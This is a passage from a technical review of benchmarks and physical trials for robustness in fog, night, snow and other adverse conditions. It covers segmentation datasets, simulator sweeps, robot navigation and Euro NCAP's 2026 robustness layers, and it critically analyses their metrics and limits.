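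The ACDC images still contained most of the information a network needed. HRNet, a stronger network, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes after training on it, but only 35.3% on ACDC. Training on ACDC instead raised its ACDC score to 75.0%, though night remained the worst condition at 65.3%. Training on both datasets gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding the hard images did not reduce its accuracy in clear weather.

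HRNet also shows that ordinary accuracy doesn't always predict accuracy in hard conditions. It was the best of four designs when trained on ACDC, but when trained only on Cityscapes it did worse on ACDC than DeepLabv2, an older design, which scored 38.0%.

### Labelling what nobody can see

Testing a network on a photograph of a snowstorm requires correct labels, even for areas where a person can't tell the road from the pavement. If annotators leave those areas blank, the test skips the hardest parts of the image, but if they guess, it may count the network's correct answers as errors.

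ACDC's annotators labelled each bad-weather image in two stages. They first labelled only what they could identify beyond doubt in the image itself. They then used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to fill in areas they had left blank and correct mistakes. For example, they might leave a strip of road blank at first because snow hid it, then identify it from the clear image. Anything still unclear stayed blank and doesn't count. The work took 3.3 hours per image on average.

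Comparing the two stages also produces a map of the pixels whose label changed. A person needed more than the bad-weather image to label these pixels. A tester can use the map to check whether a system identifies the parts of an image it can't interpret.

The method works best for objects that don't move. A clear photograph from another day can show where the kerb is, but not whether a pedestrian was standing in the dark part of the night image. For moving objects, annotators have only the video, so they won't label a person who never becomes visible in it.

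### Dashcam footage sorted by hazard

ACDC covers one country and four conditions. *WildDash* takes the opposite approach, with images from many countries and no matched partners. For it, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, in *WildDash*, adapted the CV-HAZOP checklist to the labelling of driving images and grouped the entries into ten hazards:

- blur, including damage from video compression
- anything that covers the road or changes its appearance
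- lens distortion
- the car's own bonnet in view
- objects hidden by other objects or cut off by the image border
- overexposure and glare
- underexposure, including night
- particles in the air, such as fog, rain and snow
- smudges, raindrops and reflections on the windscreen
- unusual versions of familiar objects

WildDash searched YouTube for dashcam videos that contained at least one hazard, picked about 1,800 frames and rated each hazard in each frame as "none", "low" or "high". From these frames it chose 70 images for a public set and 141 for a hidden test set. The hidden set also includes 15 negative images, on which a system is expected to fail.

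Their hazard-impact score compares a network's mIoU on images with different ratings. The published figures follow this formula:

impact = 1 − (lower of the "low" and "high" scores) ÷ (higher of the "none" and "low" scores)

One network scored 32.2% on images without overexposure, 23.5% where it was slight and 17.0% where it was severe. The impact of overexposure is 1 − 17.0 ÷ 32.2, or 0.47, the highest of the ten. (The paper prints this formula with "none" and "high" swapped, which doesn't reproduce the figures.) Underexposure came second with 0.34.

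The score is biased because the "low" images appear on both sides of the division, so it can never be negative, even for a hazard that does no harm. The same network did better on severely blurred images (32.8%) than on sharp ones (31.0%), yet blur has an impact of 0.08 because the network happened to score 28.6% on slightly blurred ones. With so few images per rating, chance alone will give most hazards an impact above zero.

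The results for each hazard also partly reflect where the images were taken. The network scored 31.3% in cities and 19.6% in tunnels. Zendel and colleagues attribute the low tunnel score to poor light, plain walls and the rarity of tunnels in the training data. A dark tunnel image counts towards the underexposure result, although only the first of these causes involves light.

WildDash gives clearer evidence about training data, where variety helped far more than quantity. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 15.4% on the hidden set, while the same design trained on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection, scored 27.4%. Using about six times as many Mapillary images raised the score only to 29.8%.

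The negative images include an aquarium, an anthill, a white wall and a street scene turned upside down. On these, the label "invalid" counts as correct, and so does a right answer where one exists, such as "road" for the upside-down road. The Cityscapes network scored 7.2% on them and the larger Mapillary network 27.4%. (Separate benchmarks, such as SegmentMeIfYouCan by Chan, Lis and colleagues, test for unexpected objects in otherwise normal scenes.)

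### What changed in WildDash 2

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the collection to 5,032 frames from more than 150 countries. The hidden test set has 776 images, 144 of them negative. The task is also harder because a system must separate individual cars and people as well as label pixels.

The new version includes a significance test, which checks whether a network's scores tend to differ between images with a hazard and images without it. For a network trained on Mapillary Vistas, the difference was significant at the usual 5% level for seven of the ten hazards. Road coverage reduced the score most, by 46.6%, followed by particles at 30.0%. Overexposure reduced it by 15.7%.

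In the first WildDash, particles had the smallest impact and overexposure the largest. The networks and scores differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but such a large change in the ranking suggests that the first one depended heavily on its small test set. Zendel and colleagues had already suspected a problem with the particles group, which mixed light snowfall with fog and heavy rain. Even in WildDash 2, only 1.9% of frames, or about 95 images, have a "high" rating for particles. Rain is difficult to collect because the drops often don't show up in a still image, or they are on the windscreen and count as a different hazard.

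The researchers then trained the network further on a mixture of Mapillary and public WildDash 2 images. The loss from road coverage fell from 46.6% to 21.0%, while the loss from a dirty or reflecting windscreen fell only from 28.7% to 26.3%. This may be because a network can learn what a snow-covered road looks like, whereas a smudge hides part of the picture.

The WildDash website recommends training on other collections and keeping its 4,256 public images for validation and testing. However, other collections don't agree on labels. In *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2022) give the example of pickups, which are trucks in one popular collection, cars in a second and vans in a third. A network that has learned one of these rules loses points when scored by another, even if it segments the pickup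 perfectly. To reduce such errors, Zendel and colleagues relabelled the vans and pickups in three older collections by hand.

### Photographs made to order

Indoors, researchers can control more of the scene. To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them how to turn each object, where to put it and which angle to photograph it from. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The resulting dataset has 50,000 test images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on those 113 kinds than on ImageNet's own photographs.

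Part of that drop came from pictures with more than one object in them, not from angles or backgrounds. Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that many pictures contain several objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming one that was there but wasn't the target. Testing on the cropped target object recovered about 10 to 15 points of the loss, but the remaining drop was large.

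The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet has since largely disappeared. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.2% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet for a model trained on images and videos paired with text. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's robustness, because models of this type usually choose among the 113 shared categories on ObjectNet but among 1,000 on ImageNet. Their training data may also contain many messy household photographs. ObjectNet therefore still tests odd angles and settings, but a high score no longer shows that a model can handle something unfamiliar.

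### Finding a position at night and underground

The navigation equivalent of ACDC's matched drives pairs a map made in one condition with a photograph taken in another. The system has to work out where the camera was and which way it pointed. *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (Sattler, Maddern and colleagues, 2018) introduces three such tests. One uses a daytime map of the German city of Aachen and photographs from day and night. The other two use repeated drives in Oxford and Pittsburgh, in different weather and seasons.

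A standard method placed 97% of the daytime photographs of Aachen within five metres and ten degrees of their true position and orientation, but only 44% of the night ones. On the night drives in Oxford, it placed fewer than 5% of the photographs that accurately. Such methods match small visual details between the photograph and the map, and darkness changes or hides many of them. Seasons cause similar trouble where trees and bushes fill the view, because the details on a leafy branch are gone by winter.

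By 2020, neural networks that learn to match points between images had solved the Aachen test at this level of accuracy. A localisation system using one of them, SuperGlue, placed all 98 night photographs within five metres. But 98 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate a delivery robot, which localises itself many times a minute, would fail often.

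Robots that move through smoke or tunnels usually have no finished map, so they must build one while tracking their own position. *SubT-MRS Dataset* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides recordings for this task, some from work for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition. Flying, walking and wheeled robots carried lidar, cameras, thermal cameras and motion sensors through more than 30 scenes, some with smoke, dust, darkness or long corridors without landmarks.

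The researchers also used the recordings for a public localisation challenge with separate rankings for accuracy and robustness. The accuracy ranking uses the usual trajectory error. The robustness score compares the robot's estimated speed and rate of turn with the true values over time, so gaps and sudden jumps count against a system. These faults matter because a robot steers by its current estimate. If the estimate jumps two metres sideways for half a second, the average error over a long run barely changes, but the robot may hit a wall.

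Everyone in such a challenge replays the same recording, which makes the comparison fair but means the system being tested can't change how the robot moves. In live operation, a robot that is losing track of its position could slow down or go back to a place it recognises, which is one of the best ways to avoid getting lost.

### Knowing what the sensors missed

ACDC's maps of unreadable pixels make it possible to test whether a network's confidence is low where the image is unreadable. Sakaridis and colleagues designed a score that rewards low confidence on those pixels and penalizes it elsewhere. The network RefineNet scored 65.3% when all its predictions were treated as certain and 62.5% when its own confidence values were used. It would have scored 68.8% if its confidence had been low on exactly the unreadable pixels. Apparently, it lost more from low confidence on readable pixels than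 it gained from low confidence on unreadable ones.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on similar questions. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions on about 1,300 frames of real driving, including frames recorded in rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models get a camera image and top-down images of the lidar and radar data. Some questions ask whether a given sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all. Others cover the positions of objects, the main source of danger, the safety of a proposed path, and what to do when visibility is poor.

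| Model | How visible is the object to this sensor? | Which sensor shows it best? | What is the risk? | Is this path safe? | What is the cautious action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 27.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 34.2 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 79.2 | 99.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 99.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models know they should be careful but don't fully understand what is risky. The last column is weak evidence even that the models know they should be careful. Alpamayo, a model built for driving, almost always chose the cautious action, although it could rarely tell what its sensors showed. A model that always picks the most careful-sounding option would probably do equally well. To find out whether caution depends on visibility, a tester would need scenes in which slowing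 down is the wrong answer.

The paper also reports that bad weather makes models worse at judging visibility, but its figures are mixed. GPT-5 was right 39.6% of the time in normal weather, 53.6% in sleet and 37.8% in fog. Gemini did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. The correct answer is presumably more often "partly" or "not at all" in bad weather, which would favour a model that leans towards those answers.

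Two of the tested models, Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3 38B, drafted the questions, and Gemini refined them before people checked them. Refining the questions may have helped Gemini, which scored 88.0% on questions about positions against GPT-5's 61.0%. Drafting them evidently didn't help the other two models much on questions about visibility. The checkers had the original 3D labels and accepted at least 97% of the questions in each category, so errors in the reference answers are probably a smaller problem than questions phrased in a way that suits one model.

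### Whether synthetic results carry over

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether models that did better on synthetic tests also did better on images with naturally occurring differences. These natural test sets included newly collected photographs, neighbouring video frames and ObjectNet. The study measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its score on the standard test predicts. A model's resistance to synthetic corruption was a poor predictor of its effective robustness on the natural sets. Most training methods meant to increase robustness gave no benefit on them either. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap between accuracy on the standard test and on the natural sets.

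By contrast, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on heavily altered photographs, and its error rate on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects fell from about 64% to 53%. Methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blurred photographs. But the same kind of training hardly helped with recognising shopfronts from another country or year.

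The type of shift explains much of the disagreement. Training on altered images teaches a network to rely less on fine texture, which blur removes and drawings lack, but it can't teach the network what shops look like in another country. Zendel and colleagues point out in their case for WildDash 2 that some shifts can be generated from existing images, while others, such as those that depend on location, have to be in the scene when someone takes the picture. Most of the real shifts Taori and colleagues used were changes of content or viewpoint, so there was little reason to expect training on noise to help.

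ACDC's results show no sign that synthetic fog was a good substitute for real fog in training, although on this account it should help, since both reduce contrast. RefineNet trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 46.4% in real fog, and a method trained on the same images with synthetic fog scored 45.6%. A related method scored 51.2% with real foggy images added to its training. Two methods that had trained on real night images, with no fog, scored 50.7% and 52.4%, although a third scored only 45.9%. These comparisons are imperfect because the methods differ in more than their training images.

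Bijelic and colleagues got a similar result when they used a neural network to turn clear images into bad-weather ones and trained the camera detector on them. It scored 77.0 in dense fog, compared with 78.3 for the detector trained only on clear images. They note that the conversion doesn't reproduce the distortions of fog or snow. Xie and colleagues got a better result for darkness. Training on synthetic corruptions raised a detector's score on real night drives, though the score stayed far below the daytime one.

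Synthetic and real tests can also favor different sensors. In the synthetic snow that Dong and colleagues added to nuScenes, a camera detector lost 86% of its score and a lidar detector 6%. In the real snow and rain that Bijelic and colleagues recorded, the camera detector lost 2% and the lidar detector 9%. The tasks differed, since one study tested detection with 3D boxes and the other with boxes in the image, and quieter roads may have made detection easier in the real snow. But a carmaker choosing sensors would draw opposite conclusions from the two results, so it should compare synthetic and real results on the same task and check how thick the synthetic snow was.

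Training on real bad weather can also improve results on synthetic tests. Yan and colleagues trained a model first on normal weather and then on real bad weather. It beat its starting point in all 20 comparisons on DriveBench, the synthetic test by Xie and colleagues, by at most 2.4 points. It also gained up to 1.3 points on clean images, so some of the improvement was unrelated to weather. Some models can answer many of DriveBench's questions without seeing the picture, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with black images before attributing the rest of the improvement to better vision.

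## Tests in simulators

If a detector misses a parked car in a recording, the camera still follows the path the human driver took. In a simulator, the software can steer, so a missed car leads to a wrong move, which may lead to a worse view. Testers call this closed-loop testing.

The tester can also thicken the fog without moving any vehicles, and nobody gets hurt if the simulated car fails to stop. The labels are exact because the program that draws the scene has the position of every object.

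### One stop sign in many kinds of weather

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues ran a controlled sweep in the CARLA simulator for *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). A simulated car drives straight towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and five object detectors process the images from its camera. Two are versions of YOLO and three of DETR, both widely used designs. All five were trained on ordinary photographs.

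The researchers first calculated how far away the car must detect the sign. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f:

stopping distance = (s × r ÷ 3.6) + s² ÷ (250 × f)

The first term is the distance the car covers before braking, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With a one-second reaction on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the total is about 26 metres. To pass, the five detectors' average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car is that close, and then stay at or above that level.

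The researchers then set cloud, rain and fog each to 0, 33 or 67% of the simulator's maximum. They placed the sun in one of three compass directions and at one of three heights (10 degrees below the horizon, or 23 or 57 degrees above it). They combined each of the 243 resulting weather conditions with a fully visible sign and with three degrees of obstruction, for 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios covered the full range of weather settings and added obstructions such as trees and graffiti.

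A grid of three fog levels by three sun heights maps the effect of both settings. Each of the nine cells covers 108 scenarios and shows the standard deviation of the model's confidence. For YOLOv8, the standard deviation was highest in the thickest fog with the sun below the horizon. Across all the maps, fog and sun height mattered more than the other weather settings.

Standard deviation measures how much the confidence varies, not how often a detector is wrong. If fog hides the sign in every run, the confidence stays near zero and the cell looks as good as one for a clear day. Vassilev and colleagues warn that low variation with low confidence indicates a systemic failure. A second map showing the share of runs in which the detectors found the sign in time would reveal such cells.

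Some individual runs show how weather and obstruction combine:

| Sign | Weather | Average confidence at stopping distance | Where confidence reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | clear day | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | day, heavy rain | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | night, cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11–12 m |
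| Altered colour and texture | clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour and texture | low sun, thick fog | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the runs that included the ambulance, it caused most of the delay in detection. Bad weather added only about two metres, which the car covers in 0.15 seconds. In the runs with the altered sign, weather had a much larger effect at the stopping distance. The researchers picked these runs because they showed strong effects, so the table can't be used to estimate how common failures were.

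The test was also too lenient in rain. Every run used the stopping distance for a dry road, but by the researchers' own formula, the stopping distance on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25 is 51 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Some testers instead use software to search for failures.

### Which sensor fails first

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) defined fog levels by how far one can see, which a percentage setting doesn't show. They recorded 666 short drives in CARLA, half by day and half by night, and released each one in clear air and with 165, 100 and 50 metres of visibility. The cars and their labels are identical in all four versions.

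The camera fog mixes each pixel's original colour with the fog's colour. The original colour's share falls with distance at the same rate as contrast does, and CARLA supplies the exact distance for every pixel. The lidar fog uses the same kind of laser-pulse model as Robo3D.

The researchers left the radar data unchanged. The radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog should barely weaken them.

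The table shows average precision for vehicles in the camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same detector, after software removed the fog | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.69 | n/a | n/a |
| 165 m | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 100 m | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 50 m | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Training the detector on fog worked much better than removing the fog. But the same program generated the training fog and the test fog, so the detector had been trained on the kind of fog it was tested on. The exact labels are also a problem because they include cars up to 100 metres away, so some of the loss in the last row comes from cars that no camera could have shown.

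Panwar and colleagues describe the camera as the sensor that fog degrades most. Consistent with that, the camera detector trained on clear images lost 61% of its score in the thickest fog. But when the training and test fog matched, a lidar detector's score fell more than the camera detector's. It scored 16% less in the thickest fog than in the lightest, compared with 7% less for the camera detector. In the thickest fog, the lidar registered almost nothing beyond 36 metres. The two tasks differ, since the lidar detector had to draw 3D boxes but only within 40 metres, so it remains unclear which sensor fails first. The answer probably depends on what the detectors were trained on.

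By design, radar cannot fail before the other sensors in this dataset. Adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score by about one point at every fog density, and by no more in thick fog than in thin. The version with radar also seems to have trained for longer, which could explain such a small gain.

For *SenseWeather*, Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AirSim, a simulator for drones and ground vehicles, to create five sites: three docks, an island base and an oil refinery. The paper describes weather damage to the colour images only. Software uses depth and infrared images to repair the colour image before passing it to an ordinary detector. The researchers trained the repair software on one dock and tested it mostly at the other four sites.

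One detector, Grounding DINO, scored 42.1 on clear images and 30.9 on damaged ones. Repairing the damaged images using colour alone raised the score to 35.7, and adding depth and infrared raised it to 41.1. The extra sensors evidently provided useful information at new sites. But this is weak evidence of how a real robot would perform in fog, which may also damage the depth readings.

Ke and colleagues also varied the strength of rain, snow, dust and fog from 0.1 to 1.0 at ten fixed viewpoints. The images became steadily less like the clear ones, but detection did not get steadily worse. The researchers conclude that weather intensity is a poor measure of how hard a scene is. Some of the unevenness may be chance, because each kind of weather had only ten images at each setting. Rain and snow changed the images far less than fog and dust at the same settings.

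### Indoor robots with damaged cameras

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated robots in apartments they had not trained in. Unlike in the experiments above, a mistake could affect the next image. In one task, a robot had to reach a given point, using a positioning sensor and compass to locate it. In the other, it had to find a kind of object, such as a television, without a positioning sensor.

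The researchers trained the robots on clean camera images and then tested them on damaged ones. They also measured how the same damage affected a photo-classification network with the same design as the robots' visual front end. All figures are percentages.

| Damage | Photographs classified correctly | Reached the point | Reached the point, with clean depth camera | Found the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
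| None | 69.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 |
| Cracked lens | 57.7 | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 |
| Narrower view | 45.4 | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 |
| Spatter on lens | 19.7 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 |
| Out of focus | 9.4 | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 |

Motion blur severely reduced the classifier's accuracy but hardly affected the robot navigating to a point. That robot already had the direction of its goal, so it needed the camera mainly to avoid walls and furniture, and a blurred image can still show where the floor ends. Blur reduced the success rate for finding an object, which requires recognising it, by about two thirds.

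This comparison is loose because photographs from the web are not views of an apartment. A closer comparison uses a detector trained on images from the same family of simulated homes. Its score fell from 62.9 to 8.0 with spatter and to 6.6 in low light, but spatter was far worse for the robot going to a point. An engineer who ranked the two problems by detection score would have fixed low light first, even though it did less harm to the robot's navigation.

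The researchers tested whether the robot could learn to cope with spatter. They trained it further on spattered images and rewarded it for reaching the goal. Success rose from 34% to 92%, so the images still contained most of the information it needed. With the narrower view, the same extra training raised success only to 73%.

They also impaired the robots' movement. Small errors in distance or direction did little harm, but when the robot could no longer turn one way, its success rate at reaching a given point fell to 21%. A robot that couldn't turn left could still have turned right eleven times instead, since each turn was 30 degrees and it had up to 300 moves, but it had never had to do this in training.

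The depth camera in these tests always worked. *NavTrust* (2026), a newer benchmark, corrupts colour images, depth images and the written instructions that some robots follow. It reports substantial performance losses for the seven systems it tested.

### Ordinary routes with one thing changed

Driving tests in CARLA often reuse the scenarios that the systems trained on, so a system may do well because it has memorised how to handle a particular arrangement of cones. To check for this, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz built 100 pairs of short routes for *Fail2Drive* (2026). One route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that uses the benchmark, defines the relative change as the difference between the two routes' scores divided by the score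 on the standard route.

| System | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −20% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −31% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −32% |
| Rule-based expert | true simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −2% |

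The average fall across the seven learned systems tested was 22.8%. The rule-based expert's results show that nearly all the altered routes were solvable, but comparing it with the learned systems would be unfair because its designers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined some of the failures and found that perception errors and driving errors did not always occur together. On a road blocked by vehicles, TransFuser++ correctly detected one of them but still planned to drive on at full speed. When parked cars stood at odd angles, it often got the angle wrong but sometimes steered around them anyway. A test that scored only perception would therefore have missed the first failure and marked the model down in the second case even when it avoided the cars.

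Some systems had learned to respond to a particular cue rather than to the obstruction itself. TransFuser++ stopped avoiding roadworks when the researchers removed the main warning sign, although the obstruction was still there. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, and its combined score fell from 100 to zero without them.

The largest losses came in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In one, the researchers blocked the road with a wall, usually printed with a life-size photograph of a road. The scores of the four strongest learned systems fell from around 100 to zero. A printed road is an unlikely hazard, but TransFuser++ had a lidar, which detects a wall whatever is printed on it.

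### Scenes rebuilt from dashcam video

Someone wrote each of these scenarios by hand, so each contains only what its writer thought of. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities.

Video from a single moving camera doesn't show whether a scene is small and nearby or large and far away. The researchers therefore match video frames with Google Street View pictures taken at known locations on the same street to work out the scale of the scene and the car's path through it. Other software finds cones, barriers and vehicles in the video and places them in 3D. The researchers then load the result and a public map into a driving simulator, where other vehicles can react to the tested car.

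In a test on a small set of recordings from instrumented cars, the method's typical error in the car's path was within 10 centimetres. The whole path could still be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

Ghosh and colleagues replay the human driver's path in the simulator to find bad reconstructions without checking thousands by hand. The drivers in the videos had no accidents, so a low driving score probably means the reconstruction or the map is wrong. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 and went into the driving test.

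This filter may remove good scenes as well as bad ones. In a set of difficult drives recorded by instrumented cars, the human drivers' paths scored only 85 on average. Roadworks that force a driver to break the usual rules are probably among the most useful test cases and also among the most likely to fail the check.

Planners trained on ordinary city driving did badly on the scenes that remained. Three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, a rule-based one scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. The planners often failed to change lanes where the roadworks required it. Every planner received the true positions of the objects around it, so these scores measure planning alone. Testing perception this way would require realistic camera images from wherever the simulated car goes. The recovered 3D scenes improve such images, but nobody has yet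 used them to test perception this way.

### Whether strange graphics explain the failures

A detector may fail in simulated fog because the images look computer-generated, rather than because of the fog. Researchers can check this in several ways.

Testers can first check how a system performs in clear simulated weather. Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors trained on real photographs. In clear weather, all five found the unobstructed sign well before the stopping distance, so CARLA's graphics alone did not prevent detection. The same check is less reassuring for SenseWeather, where one of the detectors, YOLO-World, scored only 7.5 out of 100 on clear images, so its fall to 5.7 in bad weather is weak evidence about the effect of weather.

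Another check is to change one thing and keep the graphics the same, as the paired driving routes do. Odd-looking roads and buildings appear in both routes of a pair, so they can't easily explain the difference in performance. PlanT 2.0 provides even better evidence. Its performance dropped more than any other system's, and strange graphics can't have caused the drop because it receives a list of object positions instead of images.

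Neither check shows that simulated weather behaves like real weather. Vassilev and colleagues say that CARLA greatly simplifies weather effects and that its cameras produce sharp images at speeds where a real camera's would blur, which could make a test too easy. They attribute intense glare in one run to the sun, although their settings place the sun 10 degrees below the horizon.

Researchers have done little so far to compare simulator results with real data. Vassilev and colleagues drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 mph, the detectors' average confidence was zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, confidence rose early, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, and then recovered. Late detection and sudden drops in confidence had both appeared in the simulator, so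 the real runs support those findings, although they did not include fog or rain.

The available figures on fog conflict. Panwar and colleagues trained a camera detector only on clear images, and it lost a third of its score when visibility was 100 metres. Bijelic and colleagues tested a detector on real roads that was also trained only on clear images, and it did slightly better in even thicker fog than in clear weather. The real-road test probably understates the harm, because traffic on the foggy roads was simpler and human annotators may have missed cars that the fog hid completely.

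A fog chamber would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could record a few parked cars at a measured visibility, rebuild the same scene in a simulator with the same camera, and count only the cars visible in both.

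## Physical trials of vehicles and robots

Cerema, a French public agency, runs a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand with a test area 30 metres long. The chamber can also produce rain and darkness, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020).

### How far a lidar reaches in fog

To control the fog, operators use a transmissometer, an instrument that shines light across a known distance and measures how much arrives. If L is the distance and T is the share of the light that arrives:

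visibility = L × ln(0.05) ÷ ln(T)

If 47% of the light gets across 10 metres of fog, for example, visibility is 40 metres. Cerema's instrument measures visibility every second, over a range of 5 to 1,000 metres. A second instrument measures the droplets, because two fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, researchers at the carmaker Daimler, tested four car lidars in this chamber for *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019). A helper moved half-metre-square panels along the chamber on a pole, and the researchers recorded the greatest distance at which each lidar still detected them.

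In clear air, the two Velodyne lidars in the test have a specified range of 120 metres for highly reflective objects. Once visibility fell below 40 metres, none of the four lidars detected a panel 25 metres away, even one that reflected 90% of the light. Three of them agreed to within half a metre, and the fourth, an older model, did worse. The true limits may be shorter, because the panels always faced the lidar and were wet, which can strengthen the echo.

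A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 27 metres to stop, allowing one second for reaction, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. It would therefore hit an obstacle that its lidar first detected at 25 metres. At 30 km/h it needs only 13 metres.

The chamber let the researchers try many settings in the same scene. One lidar adjusts its own laser power, and in fog its average power level was 5 out of 7, perhaps because strong echoes from nearby droplets misled its software. Raising the power by hand increased the range. Using several echoes from each pulse and adjusting the noise threshold added only a few metres. The lidars are old, so these distances may not hold for current ones.

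### Whole cars in a weather hall

ADAC, the German motoring club, tested complete cars in a weather hall run by the engineering company AVL, because a sensor's range alone doesn't determine whether a car brakes. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary dummy car or a dummy pedestrian crossing its path. The testers repeated every run several times, according to *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, an account by 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies.

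The Russian car magazine За рулем reports in *Системы помощи водителю не работают?* that only one of the six cars, the Mercedes CLA, earned a "good" rating. It stopped in time even with less than 20 metres of visibility, although it once began braking for a pedestrian and then stopped braking for no apparent reason. The camera-based Tesla Model Y handled rain and light fog, but in harder conditions it sometimes gave only a warning. The Nio EL6 has cameras, radar and lidar, yet in dense fog it braked too weakly or not at all.

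The BYD Seal neither braked nor warned the driver in heavy rain and dense fog. According to 24tv.ua's *В яких авто системи безпеки не працюють в дощ та туман*, ADAC's main demand is that cars tell the driver as soon as their sensors stop working well.

ADAC also concluded that calibration, software and the way a car combines its sensors matter more than how many sensors it has. Six cars that differ in almost every way are too few to establish that. The Nio's result shows that having a lidar isn't enough, but lidar may still help. Testing the same car with its lidar switched on and off would be a better test of whether it does.

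### Night and clutter on the test track

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, changed its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues explain that carmakers could tune a system to a few fixed tests and still sell a car that performed worse when conditions changed slightly. Euro NCAP now adds "robustness layers", which are single changes to a standard test. An appendix to its current protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), specifies which layers apply to which tests.

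| Change to the standard test | Who provides the evidence |
|---|---|
| Normal steering instead of a steering robot; small changes in the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading | The carmaker predicts the result, and Euro NCAP checks it in randomly chosen track tests |
| Darkness (1 lux), headlamp glare, roadside clutter, partly hidden targets | The carmaker, though Euro NCAP may ask for a track test |
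| Rain, fog, dirt, ice, low sun, unusual targets | The carmaker |

In the track checks, a car passes a layer if it does at least as well as its maker predicted for the standard test. For perception layers, such as darkness and weather, performance may drop somewhat as long as the function remains available. This requirement is weak for fog, because a braking system can remain available and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

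Robustness layers are also worth only about 10% of the score for frontal collisions and for leaving the lane. Another 10% depends on tests at a wider range of speeds and impact points, and the remaining 80% on the standard tests. A car that failed every robustness layer could therefore still score about 90%. Four cars in an early batch of results scored from 66% to 77% for crash avoidance, according to 24tv.ua's *Китайські авто виявились безпечніші за європейське*. These totals don't show how many points each car lost in tests in the dark.

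Carmakers helped develop the method, and they supply all the evidence on rain and fog. Euro NCAP requires them to document their data, but this is still weaker evidence than an independent test. ADAC's trial shows that independent tests in rain and fog are possible, at least at 30 km/h.

In pilot tests on four cars, Palao and colleagues made small changes to the standard test, such as adding parked cars, traffic cones or objects that hid part of a pedestrian. Some cars that had scored well in the standard test braked far less effectively after these changes. Changing how the target moved caused large losses in performance more often than changing the surroundings did.

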